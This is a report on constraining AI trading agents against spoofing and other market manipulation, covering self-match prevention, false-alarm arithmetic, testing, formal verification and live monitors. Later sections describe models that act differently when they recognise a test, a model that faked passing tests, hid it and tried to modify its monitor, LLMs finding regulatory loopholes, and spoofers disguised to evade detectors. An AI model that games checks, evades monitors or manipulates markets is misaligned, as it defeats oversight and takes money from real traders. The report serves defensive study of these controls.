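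The FCA notes that a hard limit on a basket's value also reduces the risk of someone abusing the system to commit financial crime. A $4 billion limit does this only for enormous orders, as it is tens of thousands of times the value of the false bid in the example. Catching small spoofs takes a separate surveillance system. In another case, the FCA fined the same Citigroup firm £12.6 million over gaps in how it detected market abuse.

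### Self-match prevention

Self-match prevention is the closest thing in today's markets to infrastructure that refuses manipulative trades. An exchange's matching software usually has no information about who owns an account, so a trading firm registers an identifier and attaches it to orders from accounts that should not trade with each other. When two orders with the same identifier are about to trade, the software cancels one or both.

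Suppose 300 shares are on offer at €10.02. The first 200 in the queue belong to other people, and the last 100 come from an agent's own account. The agent sends an order to buy 300 at that price. The first 200 trade normally, but the last 100 would come from the agent itself, and the software finds the same identifier on both orders. Depending on the setting, it cancels the agent's old offer, so that the rest of the buy order can stay in the book as a bid, or it cancels the rest of the buy order and leaves the offer in place.

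The check is fast because it only compares two labels, regardless of why either order exists. It would have stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5's self-matches in the market-making test. A wrongful refusal also does little harm, since an owner rarely has a good reason to trade with itself.

Large firms are an exception. Two desks at a bank may manage separate portfolios and unknowingly trade with each other in good faith. Giving both desks the same identifier blocks these trades, but giving them different ones can let a real wash trade between them through. The firm usually chooses how to assign identifiers, and on many exchanges it also decides whether to use the feature at all.

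A wash trader can exploit this by opening accounts with two brokers, which will normally send different identifiers. The brokers may also miss the trades. When one broker reaches the exchange through another, the second may see only a combined account for all the first one's customers. The SEC therefore allows the second broker to sign a written contract making the first responsible for surveillance for wash sales and marking the close, although the second remains responsible for the overall system. Self-match prevention also cannot detect two separate owners who agree to trade back and forth, as the coffee roasters did in the simulation described earlier.

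The feature can even help a spoofer. The CFTC's *Complaint* (2015) against the Chicago trader Igor Oystacher and his firm, 3Red Trading, concerned five futures products on at least four exchanges. The two allegedly placed large orders that they did not want filled, then sent an order in the opposite direction. Their commercial trading software prevented a trader's own orders from matching, so it automatically cancelled the large orders, which would otherwise have traded with the new one. According to the complaint, this let the defendants cancel and reverse direction within five milliseconds, before other traders could react. The CFTC counted 1,316 instances on 51 trading days.

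The case ended in December 2016 with a consent order, in which the court found that the defendants had spoofed. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016) reports a $2.5 million penalty and three years of independent monitoring of their futures trading.

The function prevented a self-match, as intended, but it did so by cancelling the older orders. If it had rejected the new order instead, the large orders would have stayed in the book, where other traders could fill them, until the defendants cancelled them separately. Rejecting the new order does inconvenience honest traders who change their minds, because they have to cancel their old orders before they can reverse. A less intrusive remedy would be to record every automatic cancellation as if the trader had requested it, so that a detector such as Byrd's can include it in the sequence.

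### The arithmetic of false alarms

Checking for spoofing is harder than checking whether two labels match, so a spoofing check would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a market produces 10 million order sequences a day, 1,000 of them manipulative, and a detector catches 99% of the manipulative ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the honest ones.

- It stops 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 manipulative sequences and misses 10.
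- It also stops 0.001 × 9,999,000 = 9,999 honest sequences.

Only 9% of the 10,989 alarms are correct. The detector rarely flags an honest sequence, but honest sequences outnumber manipulative ones by about 10,000 to one, so most alarms are still false. The next table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Honest sequences stopped per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
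|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 91% |

Byrd's detector had a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.007%. In his test set, where about one sequence in 31 was spoofing, 99.8% of its alarms were correct. In this hypothetical market, the same error rates would produce about 710 false alarms a day, and only 58% of alarms would be correct. That percentage would probably be lower in practice because his test was so narrow.

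Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge such a system. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the sequences. Koduru's detector, trained by reinforcement learning, was about 99% accurate but rarely identified spoofing.

The number of manipulative sequences is also a guess, because nobody can count the spoofs that go undetected. If there were only 100 a day, 1% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. Successful deterrence would also make spoofing rarer, so a larger share of the refusals would fall on honest traders.

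### Blocking, delaying and flagging

Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system blocks the orders, the harm this prevents can be compared with the harm it causes. The spoof in the invented share cost the buyers €30, so stopping 990 of them would save €29,700 a day. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if the average wrongful refusal cost honest traders less than about €3. A trader who has to pay one cent more per share for 1,000 shares because of a refusal loses €10. If that loss were typical, blocking would do more than three times as much damage as it prevented.

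This comparison is rough. Many honest orders would never have traded, so refusing them does no harm, and blocking might deter some spoofers. Larger spoofs would also justify more false alarms. Still, the calculation suggests that even a detector with an error rate of one in a thousand can be too inaccurate to block orders automatically.

Delaying the orders leaves time for a second check. Suppose the system holds them for half a second while a slower program examines them, and that this program clears 90% of the honest sequences and, by mistake, 5% of the manipulative ones. The system then refuses about 940 manipulative sequences and 1,000 honest ones, and the other 9,000 or so honest ones go through half a second late. That delay would hardly matter to a pension fund, but it would matter to the market maker from the earlier example, which responds to a trade in a tenth of that time.

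The second program needs different evidence, such as the customer's orders in other accounts or the agent's log of when it plans to cancel, because it will tend to repeat the first program's mistakes if it only looks at the same sequence again. Delaying a bid before it reaches the book also doesn't show whether the agent will cancel it once it is there.

Flagging lets all the orders through and leaves the alarms to be reviewed later. It doesn't obstruct honest traders, but it doesn't protect the buyers from the first spoof either. Reviewing 10,989 alarms at five minutes each would occupy about 115 people for an eight-hour day. RTS 6 requires firms to review their surveillance systems at least once a year, including how well they minimise both false alarms and misses.

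Flagging lets the firm accumulate evidence about each account. If ten accounts were responsible for all 1,000 manipulative sequences, each would collect about 99 alarms a day, while 5,000 honest accounts would get two each if the false alarms were spread evenly. The firm could then examine ten accounts instead of 10,989 alarms. In practice, honest market makers would also collect many alarms because they trade so much, but their large orders do sometimes get filled. The firm could use this difference to clear most of these market makers.

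Blocking an order is justified when it would match one from another account with the same owner, because the facts are clear and a mistaken block does little harm. A single suspicious sequence of orders usually justifies only a flag. After repeated flags, the broker can lower the account's size limit or delay its large orders while someone investigates.

### What wrongful refusals cost

Refusing an order can itself distort a price, as an earlier incident at Citigroup shows. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The two orders should have cancelled each other out, but according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed that the purchase had failed, split it in two and managed to submit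 2 million shares of it before the closing auction ended. They noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The outcome resembled marking the close, although nobody intended it and the limit worked correctly. The same could happen to an agent if a control rejected one of two linked orders. A refusal should therefore give the sender the reason, and the system should treat linked orders together where it can identify them.

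Repeated refusals can also lead honest traders to offer fewer shares. Suppose a market maker is offering the 400 shares at €10.03 and withdraws because the broker keeps blocking its bids. A customer who buys 500 shares would then have to pay €10.04 for the last 200, or €2 more. Every large buyer would pay the extra, but no single customer would be likely to complain. Some firms raised the effect on liquidity when the SEC consulted on its rule. One asked for controls that take into account cancellation rates, which are also useful for detecting spoofing.

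The burden would fall unevenly. The SEC expects brokers to consider a customer's type, trading patterns and order history when setting limits on duplicate orders. This reduces false alarms, but a new customer or newly released agent has no history and may face stricter limits than an established firm that trades in the same way. If only some brokers adopt a spoofing check, both spoofers and fast honest traders have a reason to move to brokers without one. The SEC said it applied one set of obligations across all markets for a similar reason, to give firms less scope to seek out the weakest rules.

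The Bank of England is considering a kill switch that could halt trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. This would be the broadest refusal of all, but it would stop honest traders as well, so it makes sense for a market in collapse but not for a suspected spoof.

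Even an accurate check at the exchange gets its best evidence of spoofing only when the trader cancels. Refusing the cancellation would trap honest market makers and conflict with RTS 6 and RTS 7, which require firms and exchanges to be able to cancel unfilled orders in an emergency. Changes to market design could make quick cancellation less useful to a spoofer, but under the present rules the exchange or broker can mostly act only on the trader's later orders. The first few spoofs from a new account would therefore still succeed.

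## Testing and proving that the constraint holds

A broker or exchange can usually act against a spoofer only after the first few spoofs, so before its agent sends any orders, a firm needs evidence that the constraint holds. Most evidence comes from tests, which cover only a sample of the situations the agent will meet. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, but in practice only for small, fixed programs.

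A reasonable procedure has five stages:

| Stage | What a good result can establish |
|---|---|
| Test in a simulated market | The agent doesn't manipulate even when the simulated traders make it profitable |
| Test against known manipulative episodes | The controls recognise the kinds of manipulation that authorities have already found |
| Release with small limits | The agent and its controls work among real traders, at a small size |
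| Monitor live trading | The agent has not broken the monitored rules so far |
| Test again after every retraining | The new version passes the tests that the old version passed |

Failures do more harm as the agent moves from simulation to release. Spoofing harms nobody in a simulator, but after release it takes money from real buyers.

### What a simulated market can miss

In a simulated market, software simulates the exchange and all the other traders. A tester can run thousands of trading days and, unlike in a real market, repeat the same day with and without a suspicious order. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to test in an environment separate from their live systems. An exchange, broker or vendor may supply the environment, but the firm remains responsible for the testing.

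The result depends heavily on how the simulated traders react. If they all ignored the order book, a false bid for 10,000 shares would attract no buyers. A profit-seeking agent would then have no reason to place one, and would pass the test even without a constraint. The tester should therefore begin with a program that is known to spoof and confirm that it makes money. Byrd did this with his hand-written spoofer before he trained any agent.

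Even so, only Byrd's ten fast traders watched the order book, and they all used the same signal. His spoofer earned less from small false orders because they drew less response. But how far the false orders sat from the best price made no difference within the range he tested. Distance probably would matter in a real market, since traders have less reason to care about a bid that is unlikely to trade soon.

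Real traders also adapt. A fast trader that loses money to false bids on Monday may ignore large bids by Friday. If the simulated traders are too easy to fool, the agent may fail a test that it would have passed in reality, which makes extra work for the firm. Simulated traders that are too sceptical are more dangerous because spoofing earns little against them, so the agent may pass a test that it would have failed in reality. It makes sense to run the agent against several populations and give most weight to the one where spoofing is most profitable. One population should include copies of the agent, because the AFM wants firms to test for models that react to the same signals in the same way and so amplify each other.

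### Replaying known manipulation

Records from past cases are a useful check on a simulator, because real people devised the manipulation and real traders fell for it. Firms already need some of the equipment for this, because RTS 6 requires their surveillance systems to be able to replay and analyse past orders and trades.

A tester can feed a record such as Coscia's to a filter or detector, one order at a time, and check whether it flags a problem before the cancellation, while there is still time to protect other traders. The tester should also include records of honest trading from the same days to count false alarms.

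Replay works less well for testing the agent itself. The traders in the record have already acted and can't respond to a new bid, so spoofing would have no effect. The tester has to rebuild the episode in a simulator, with the same prices and holdings but traders that can react.

Good records are also scarce, because public data doesn't identify traders. Byrd's review of earlier research describes several workarounds. One group used private data from a Brazilian brokerage that gave each trader a consistent anonymous identifier, and another used data that Chinese regulators supplied after publicised enforcement actions. A third group inserted artificial spoofing into historical data for four stocks. Enforcement records cover only manipulators who were caught, so a system that recognises all of them may still miss more careful manipulators.

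Wang and colleagues produced harder cases by training two programs against each other, one to disguise spoofing as market making and the other to detect it. A firm could use the disguised sequences as test cases, although they too are only as realistic as the market that produced them.

### Proving a property for every case

Formal verification shows that a program meets a stated property for every possible input. Someone expresses the program and the property as mathematics, and software searches for a proof. If the program lacks the property, the software can often produce a counterexample, a specific case where the program fails.

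The rule that caps an agent's bids at five times its own sell offers is small enough to illustrate this. Suppose a firm writes a filter that checks every new bid against the cap. It then asks for a proof that the agent can never place a sell order while its bids exceed the cap. The software would return something like this:

1. The agent has no shares on offer, so it looks like the pension fund. The filter accepts its bid for 10,000 shares.
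2. The agent offers 1,000 shares for sale. The filter checks only bids, so it accepts this order as well.

This is the original spoof with the first two orders swapped. The firm can repair the filter by checking sales too. Let *B* be the number of shares in the agent's unfilled bids and *S* the number in its sell orders, both counted as if the new order were already in the book. The filter accepts the new order only if

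*S* = 0 or *B* ≤ 5 × *S*

In the swapped spoof, *B* is 10,000 and *S* would be 1,000, so the filter refuses the sale. The proof that no accepted order breaks the cap is now short, because every new order is either a purchase or a sale and the same condition applies to both. If *B*, *S* and the new order can each be up to a million shares, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 60,000 years.

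The proof, like a shield's guarantee, covers only the rule as written, and this rule applies only when the filter accepts an order. An agent could offer 2,000 shares, bid for 10,000 and then cancel half of the offer, leaving its bids at ten times its remaining offer. The firm would have to check a stronger property to discover this, and would then have to decide whether to restrict cancellations.

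Researchers have applied the method to finance for about a decade, mostly to trading venues. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, Passmore and Ignatovich (2017) argued that it was important and identified open problems. They also developed Imandra, a programming language and verification system. According to *Double Auctions* (2024), Imandra can prove or refute properties of an algorithm, or describe how the algorithm behaves.

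Their best-known example concerns a dark pool, a private venue that doesn't display its order book, run by the Swiss bank UBS. The SEC had fined UBS $14 million over unfairness in the pool's design (Passmore, 2024). The team modelled the order-ranking rules that UBS had filed with the SEC in June 2015. Imandra reports in its published notebook that the ranking was not transitive, meaning that order A could rank ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

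For example, suppose a later bid goes ahead of an earlier one only if it is more than one cent higher.

| Bid | Price | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | €10.00 | First |
| B | €10.01 | Second |
| C | €10.02 | Third |

Bid A beats bid B, and B beats bid C, because the winner in each pair is earlier and the prices are only one cent apart. But C beats A because its price is two cents higher. No queue can satisfy all three comparisons, so who trades first depends on the order in which the software compares the bids. A tester who tried only pairs of bids would find nothing wrong, because each comparison looks fair on its own.

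The UBS analysis used only public documents, so it covered the filed description, not the software that UBS ran. Passmore asks of any venue whether its fast production system conforms to the design. Imandra's *AI Case Study*, a vendor white paper, proposes testing the production system against the model. *Double Auctions* narrows the gap between design and software by generating working programs directly from its proofs. That took about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of code for a matching procedure with precise rules. *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) extends the approach to continuous trading, with checkers fast enough to help monitor existing exchanges.

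Sarswat and Singh (2020) explain in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* why so much work starts with venues. If traders can exploit a flaw in the matching software to jump the queue, more complex algorithms built on it can't be trusted either. In work on trading algorithms themselves, Passmore describes building a model of one and checking it against goals derived from MiFID II and American rules for private venues.

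A large neural network is much harder to verify. In a common type of network, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input. A network with only 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a language model has far more units. Provers can rule out many patterns at once, but not nearly enough for a model of that size. The property is also hard to state because no formula captures the legal ban on manipulation. Retraining changes the network, so the firm would need a new proof each time.

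The firm can avoid these problems by proving that the filter enforces the constraint, instead of proving anything about the network. The proof then holds for whatever orders the network proposes, even after retraining, as long as every order must pass through the filter and the agent can't change it.

More recent work aims to make the models easier to build. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) presents an agent that turns ordinary source code into a formal model. The software can then divide the possible inputs into regions where the program behaves the same way, and generate tests for each region. For a filter, this could reveal a case that nobody had thought to test. But if the agent mistranslates the code, the proof applies to the wrong program. Any part the agent can't model also becomes an assumption that someone has to check. None of these projects proves that a learned trading agent will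 not spoof.

### Small limits and a live monitor

Before a firm releases an algorithm, RTS 6 requires the firm to limit the number of securities and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. The firm should also watch the algorithm more closely than usual.

Small order limits reduce the damage a bad agent can do, but they also reduce its incentive to manipulate the market. If an agent can bid for only 500 shares, a false bid may not influence other traders, so a month without spoofing is weak evidence of how the agent would behave with 10,000. The firm should therefore raise the limit in steps and treat each step as a new test. An agent that behaves well for ten weeks at 500 shares should still be tested at 2,000 before it moves to a higher limit.

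During live trading, a runtime monitor checks each event against a fixed rule. RTS 6 already contains a suitable model. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the firm's system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A similar rule for spoofing, in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, would be:

□ (alarm → (¬bid W cleared))

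The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if that ever happens". The whole formula means that whenever there is an alarm, the agent sends no new bid until an authorised person has cleared it.

Suppose the three-threshold pattern rule flags suspicious cancellations, and the third flag of the day counts as an alarm. The spoofer already has two.

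| Time | Event | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Bid for 10,000 shares | Allows it |
| 0.6 s | Sale of 1,000 shares | Allows it |
| 0.7 s | Cancellation of the bid | Allows it and raises the alarm |
| 1.0 s | New bid for 10,000 shares | Refuses it |
| 20 min | A risk manager clears the alarm | Allows bids again |

The spoofer earns €120 from three spoofs before the monitor stops it. The lock needs to store only whether an alarm is open, so a firm could also prove that the code implements the formula correctly.

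An honest market maker with three false alarms would also lose its ability to bid, possibly for 20 minutes. The firm can raise the number of flags needed to trigger the block or have staff ready to respond quickly. The trader who profits from the agent should not be the person who clears the alarm. Someone from the independent risk function, which RTS 6 requires to monitor trading alongside the trader, would be a natural choice.

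### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test sequences without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. A higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number of clean tests, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

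The true rate may be zero. But if the agent produces a million sequences a day, the test can't rule out 300 violations daily.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Violations per day at a million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A single violation among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 474 a day. The firm could learn from that violation how the agent fails, so it should investigate before running another batch.

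The assumption that the tests are independent is generous. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the firm has effectively run only 100 tests. The upper bound on the violation rate is then about 3%, or 30,000 violations a day. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 240 refusals of one explicit request may not be independent either. Even if they were, the upper bound would be 1.2%, and it would apply only to requests like that one.

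The calculation also assumes that live trading resembles the tests. Suppose the agent always spoofs in one rare situation, which occurs in one in 100,000 test sequences. A batch of 10,000 sequences would miss it about 90% of the time. In a real market the situation might be more common, or a profit-seeking agent might learn to create it. Violations could also cluster, with thousands in one day after months with none.

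Finally, a clean test means only that the detector found nothing. If the detector misses half of all violations at random, the bound doubles to 600 a day. If it misses one kind of manipulation completely, the test provides no bound for that kind.

Firms should therefore run some of their tests in situations where spoofing would be unusually profitable. These tests are more likely to expose a weak constraint than another thousand run in quiet markets. They don't give a simple estimate of how often the agent would spoof on a typical day, because the firm chose the situations for their difficulty.

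### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The AFM warns that a language model may sometimes comply because it recognises that it is being evaluated. Its sources include *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert rule-breaking. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and this awareness itself made covert actions less likely. The researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Newer models have since replaced both, but there is little reason to expect more capable models to be worse at recognising tests.

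The AFM also describes an experiment by Anthropic in which a language model learned to pass programming tests without doing the work, for example by ending a program early so that the tests appeared to succeed. The model then concealed this and tried to modify the code that monitored it. A trading agent should therefore have no access to the software that scores its tests or raises alarms about it.

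Many details can reveal that a market is simulated. The company names may be invented, the account may start with exactly $100,000, and there may be no news. A reinforcement-learning agent has no concept of a test, but it can still behave differently in a simulation if, for example, trades there always arrive at regular intervals.

Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on recognising a test by varying the clues that it is in one. Suppose an agent commits two violations in 5,000 sequences in an obviously artificial market, and 20 in 5,000 sequences in a market built from recent real data. Its apparent good behaviour then depends partly on the setting. The second rate, 0.4%, is the better guide to live trading, though it may still be too low if the agent noticed some remaining clue. The firm should also compare test results with live records. If the agent cancels 20% of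 its large bids in tests but 60% in the market, something is wrong with the tests or the agent, even if no alarm has gone off.

A fixed filter, such as the cap on bids, applies the same condition in a test as in live trading, which is another reason to rely on fixed filters for the rules they can express.

### European testing duties and retraining

RTS 6 requires a firm to set out how it develops and tests an algorithm before release, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The testing must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended manner, complies with the regulation and the venue's rules, and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. These requirements don't mention manipulation explicitly, though a venue's rules will normally forbid it. RTS 6 also sets no minimum number of test sequences that an algorithm must complete without placing manipulative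 orders. It sets a quantity only for capacity tests, which must show once a year that systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

Firms must also assess themselves every year. The risk management function writes a validation report on the algorithms, controls and compliance. Internal auditors review the report, if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

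An agent that learns can change a lot in a year. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, addressed this in February 2026 in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Firms have to test again after every material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component, changing a control's thresholds and replacing an outside provider. The last example would cover a broker that switches its agent from one language model to another. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

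Under the guidance, supervisors should examine how firms account for AI in the annual self-assessment, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. These rules still apply to an agent when a trader has to authorise its orders, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if software chooses the price, size or timing of an order.

Frequent retraining gives unsafe versions more chances to pass testing. Suppose a firm retrains its agent every night, about 250 times a year, and runs 10,000 tests on each version. A version that violates the rule in 3 of every 10,000 tests on average has a 5% chance of passing all of them. If every version were that bad, about 12 would pass during the year. At ten seconds per test, 100 computers could test a version in about 17 minutes. Some tests should stay the same each time, so that the firm notices if an agent that used to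 avoid all of 200 known spoofing opportunities now avoids only 191. Others should be new and hidden from the developers, who might otherwise train the agent to pass them.

The AFM goes further than asking for another test. Because later training can weaken a safeguard, it wants firms to be able to show that integrity constraints remain effective after release and retraining. It proposes minimum records of four things:

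- the versions of the model
- its retraining history
- changes to its objective function, which defines what it tries to maximise
- interventions in its operation

RTS 6 already requires firms to record when someone made a material change to trading software, who made and approved it, and what it was. The AFM's list would make it easier to connect a suspicious order with the model and objective that produced it. But a complete history of changes doesn't show that the constraint still holds, so the firm also needs test results from before and after each change.

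### Evidence to ask for

An auditor, broker or supervisor who has to judge such a system should ask for:

- the exact rule, with its thresholds, and a list of the kinds of manipulation it doesn't cover
- the profit that a known spoofer makes in the simulator, to show that the agent had something to resist
- results on recorded cases of manipulation, including the order at which the controls first objected, and on honest trading from the same days
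- the number of tests and of distinct scenarios, every violation found, and the resulting upper bound
- a comparison of the agent's conduct in obvious tests, realistic tests and live trading
- for any proof, the property in plain words, its assumptions, and evidence that the running software matches the model and that no order can bypass it
- the live record at each size limit, with all alarms and refusals and the name of whoever cleared them
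- results of the same tests before and after each retraining, together with the four records that the AFM proposes
- a working copy of every released version, so that an outsider can run tests that the firm did not choose

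## How constraints are gamed, weakened or removed

An agent can pass every pre-release test and still manipulate the market a few months later. The agent may learn to get around its constraint, later training may weaken the constraint, or someone may remove it or feed the agent false information. The cause determines whether a pre-trade control at the broker or exchange would still stop the orders.

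### Learning around the rule

The AFM illustrates specification gaming with a boat-racing game in which an agent that was supposed to finish as fast as possible drove in circles to collect bonus points instead. A rule against manipulation can fail in a similar way. If a trading agent loses reward whenever the three-threshold pattern rule flags it, it learns to avoid flags. It can do that by giving up spoofing or by spoofing in a way the rule misses, and the reward does not favour the honest option.

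*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) tests how readily language models find such gaps in written rules. Its benchmark, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes. One is the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, which gives company insiders a defence against insider-trading charges if they trade under a plan made before they had the inside information. Another 20 systems have loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

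In each system, the training runs as follows:

1. A fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes six plans for getting a high score. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes, and it doesn't see how the simulator works.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decides which actions each plan involves, estimates the consequences and adds up the points.
3. A plan that breaks a rule earns no reward. A plan that complies earns some, and more if it beats the best score so far. The training then makes the better plans more likely.
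4. Each loophole that worked becomes a new amendment forbidding it, and the next round begins.

After ten rounds, the researchers compared the model's strategies with the real amendments. Recall is the share of amendments whose loophole the model had found. Precision is the share of its strategies that matched an amendment. The three comparison methods were also limited to 60 plans but did not train the model.

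| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans at once, without feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the new amendments | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

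Liu and colleagues emphasise how much training adds, but simply asking the untrained model for 60 high-scoring plans uncovered more than half of the real loopholes, and in the invented worlds this worked better than training. A firm therefore can't assume that a language-model agent is safe from this problem because nobody has trained it on profits, since a demanding target in its instructions might be enough to cause it.

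The usual defences, refusal and self-review, did little. The model often refused when asked outright to hack the system, but almost never when asked to maximise a score, even when the resulting plan exploited the same kind of gap. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.

When the penalties in the scoring were made up to 20 times larger, the model took longer to find its first loophole but found about as many overall. The penalty formula for trading agents, *r′* = *r* − λΘ, suggests why. If the agent finds a form of spoofing that the detector scores at zero (Θ = 0), the penalty is zero however large λ is.

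The researchers also tried restricting the training itself, for example by making the model's plans less varied. In the three systems where they tested this, average recall fell from 0.70 to 0.57 at best. For Rule 10b5-1 alone, recall was 0.40 without a restriction and between 0.30 and 0.60 with one. Stronger restrictions didn't consistently work better, so many of these differences are probably noise.

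Closing the loopholes one by one was only partly effective. In five systems, the researchers kept doing this for 100 rounds. The model found 65 loopholes in the airline-ticket rules, which had 54 amendments by the end. Later plans often kept the original trick and met only the wording of the amendment. But scores peaked early in most of these systems, and in four of the five, no plan passed the checks in the last round.

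These results don't mean that 61% of market rules would fail. The researchers chose the real regulations for their known loopholes, some of which the model had probably read about. A language model simulated all the consequences. Human annotators accepted its reading of the plans in about 90% of the cases they checked, but no real regulator or trader responded to a plan. The strategies are also only written plans. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten amendments at once, mostly by listing well-known tricks, whereas an agent that spoofs has to carry out its plan against other traders within seconds. On the other hand, a leading model would probably find more loopholes than Qwen3-30B did.

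Liu and colleagues' list of loophole types is useful for reviewing a trading rule before anyone relies on it. Four of the ten types apply directly:

| Type of loophole | Where it could arise in trading | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct gathers just below a threshold | The size ratio of five in the pattern rule | Look for clusters just below the threshold |
| The agent improves the measurement, not the conduct | The detector's score | Also measure other traders' losses |
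| The agent picks the most lenient of several rules | Market practices that only some countries accept | Apply the strictest rule everywhere |
| A key term is vague | What counts as a "genuine" order | Require that the agent be content with a full fill |

None of these defences is conclusive. For instance, an honest market maker that wants to avoid false alarms will also keep its ratios just below five, so a cluster there is only a reason to look more closely. A firm could also run the SocioHack procedure on its own rulebook and have an expert check the loopholes it finds.

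A control at the broker would catch an agent that has learned to evade a rule only if the control uses a different rule or better evidence. If the broker applies the same three thresholds, the agent will pass that check too. Standard limits on price and size don't help either. Fill rates over several weeks are harder to game, because the agent can raise them only by letting other traders fill its large orders.

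Each refusal also gives a learning agent information. If the broker replies that the ratio was 5.3 and the limit is 5, the agent knows exactly how far it can go next time. The broker should therefore name the rule the order broke but not the threshold.

### What a disguise costs the manipulator

An agent that learns to evade a detector may lose much of what made spoofing profitable. The disguised test cases mentioned earlier come from a 2020 experiment in *Market Manipulation*, in which Wang and Wellman trained a manipulator and a detector against each other in a simulated market. They started with a hand-written spoofer and a detector that could distinguish it from a market maker. They then used a neural network to alter the spoofer's orders until they looked like a market maker's, and retrained the detector on the disguised orders. They repeated this until they had three generations of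 disguised orders.

To measure the effect on prices, they reran the simulation with the disguised orders, keeping the same traders and arrival times. The last column shows how many trades the false orders led to, relative to how often the manipulator entered the market.

| Version | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Price effect, relative to the original | Payoff | Unwanted trades per visit |
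|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | – | 100% | 100% | 411 | 0 |
| First disguise | 0.59% | 100% | 50% | 362 | 0.14 |
| Second disguise | 0% | 100% | 30% | 310 | 0.26 |
| Third disguise | 0% | 100% | 22% | 303 | 0.59 |
| Same strategy without false orders | – | – | 0% | 324 | 0 |

Each disguise fooled the existing detector almost completely, so a firm that trains a detector once and never updates it should expect it to fail. But from the second disguise onwards, the manipulator earned no more than a trader using the same strategy without false orders. The disguise also exposed the manipulator to unwanted trades. A detector that forces manipulators to behave like market makers can therefore be useful even when it doesn't catch them.

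This conclusion may be too optimistic. The network learned to fool the detector while changing the original orders as little as possible, but its training did not directly reward profit. An agent trained for profit might find a disguise that gives up less of it. Wang and Wellman leave open whether a cleverer adaptation could keep more of the manipulation's effect.

The detector also classified whole order streams from a trading session, so it would be more useful for surveillance than for refusing the first false bid. A broker is still well placed to run such a detector, because the broker can retrain it on orders from all its customers, and an agent can't easily practise against it in private.

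### Safeguards that fade with later training

A constraint can also disappear without anyone trying to evade it. In the earlier example of reward shaping, the detector reduced the reward for a €40 spoof to €4. Suppose an honest trade in the same situation earns €10, so the agent prefers it. A year later, another team retrains the agent on recent data and leaves the detector out of the reward.

In Byrd's method, each new experience moves the estimated value of an action at least a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Ignoring any later rewards, the smallest update after a spoof is:

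*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1 × (40 − *Q*)

The agent's first spoof raises the estimate from €4 to €7.60, and the second raises it to €10.84, which makes spoofing look better than the honest trade. If the agent chooses between the two using Byrd's softmax rule with values in euros, it will take about 400 choices on average to try the first spoof, but only about 12 more to try the second. The team might never notice, because the agent's profits would go up.

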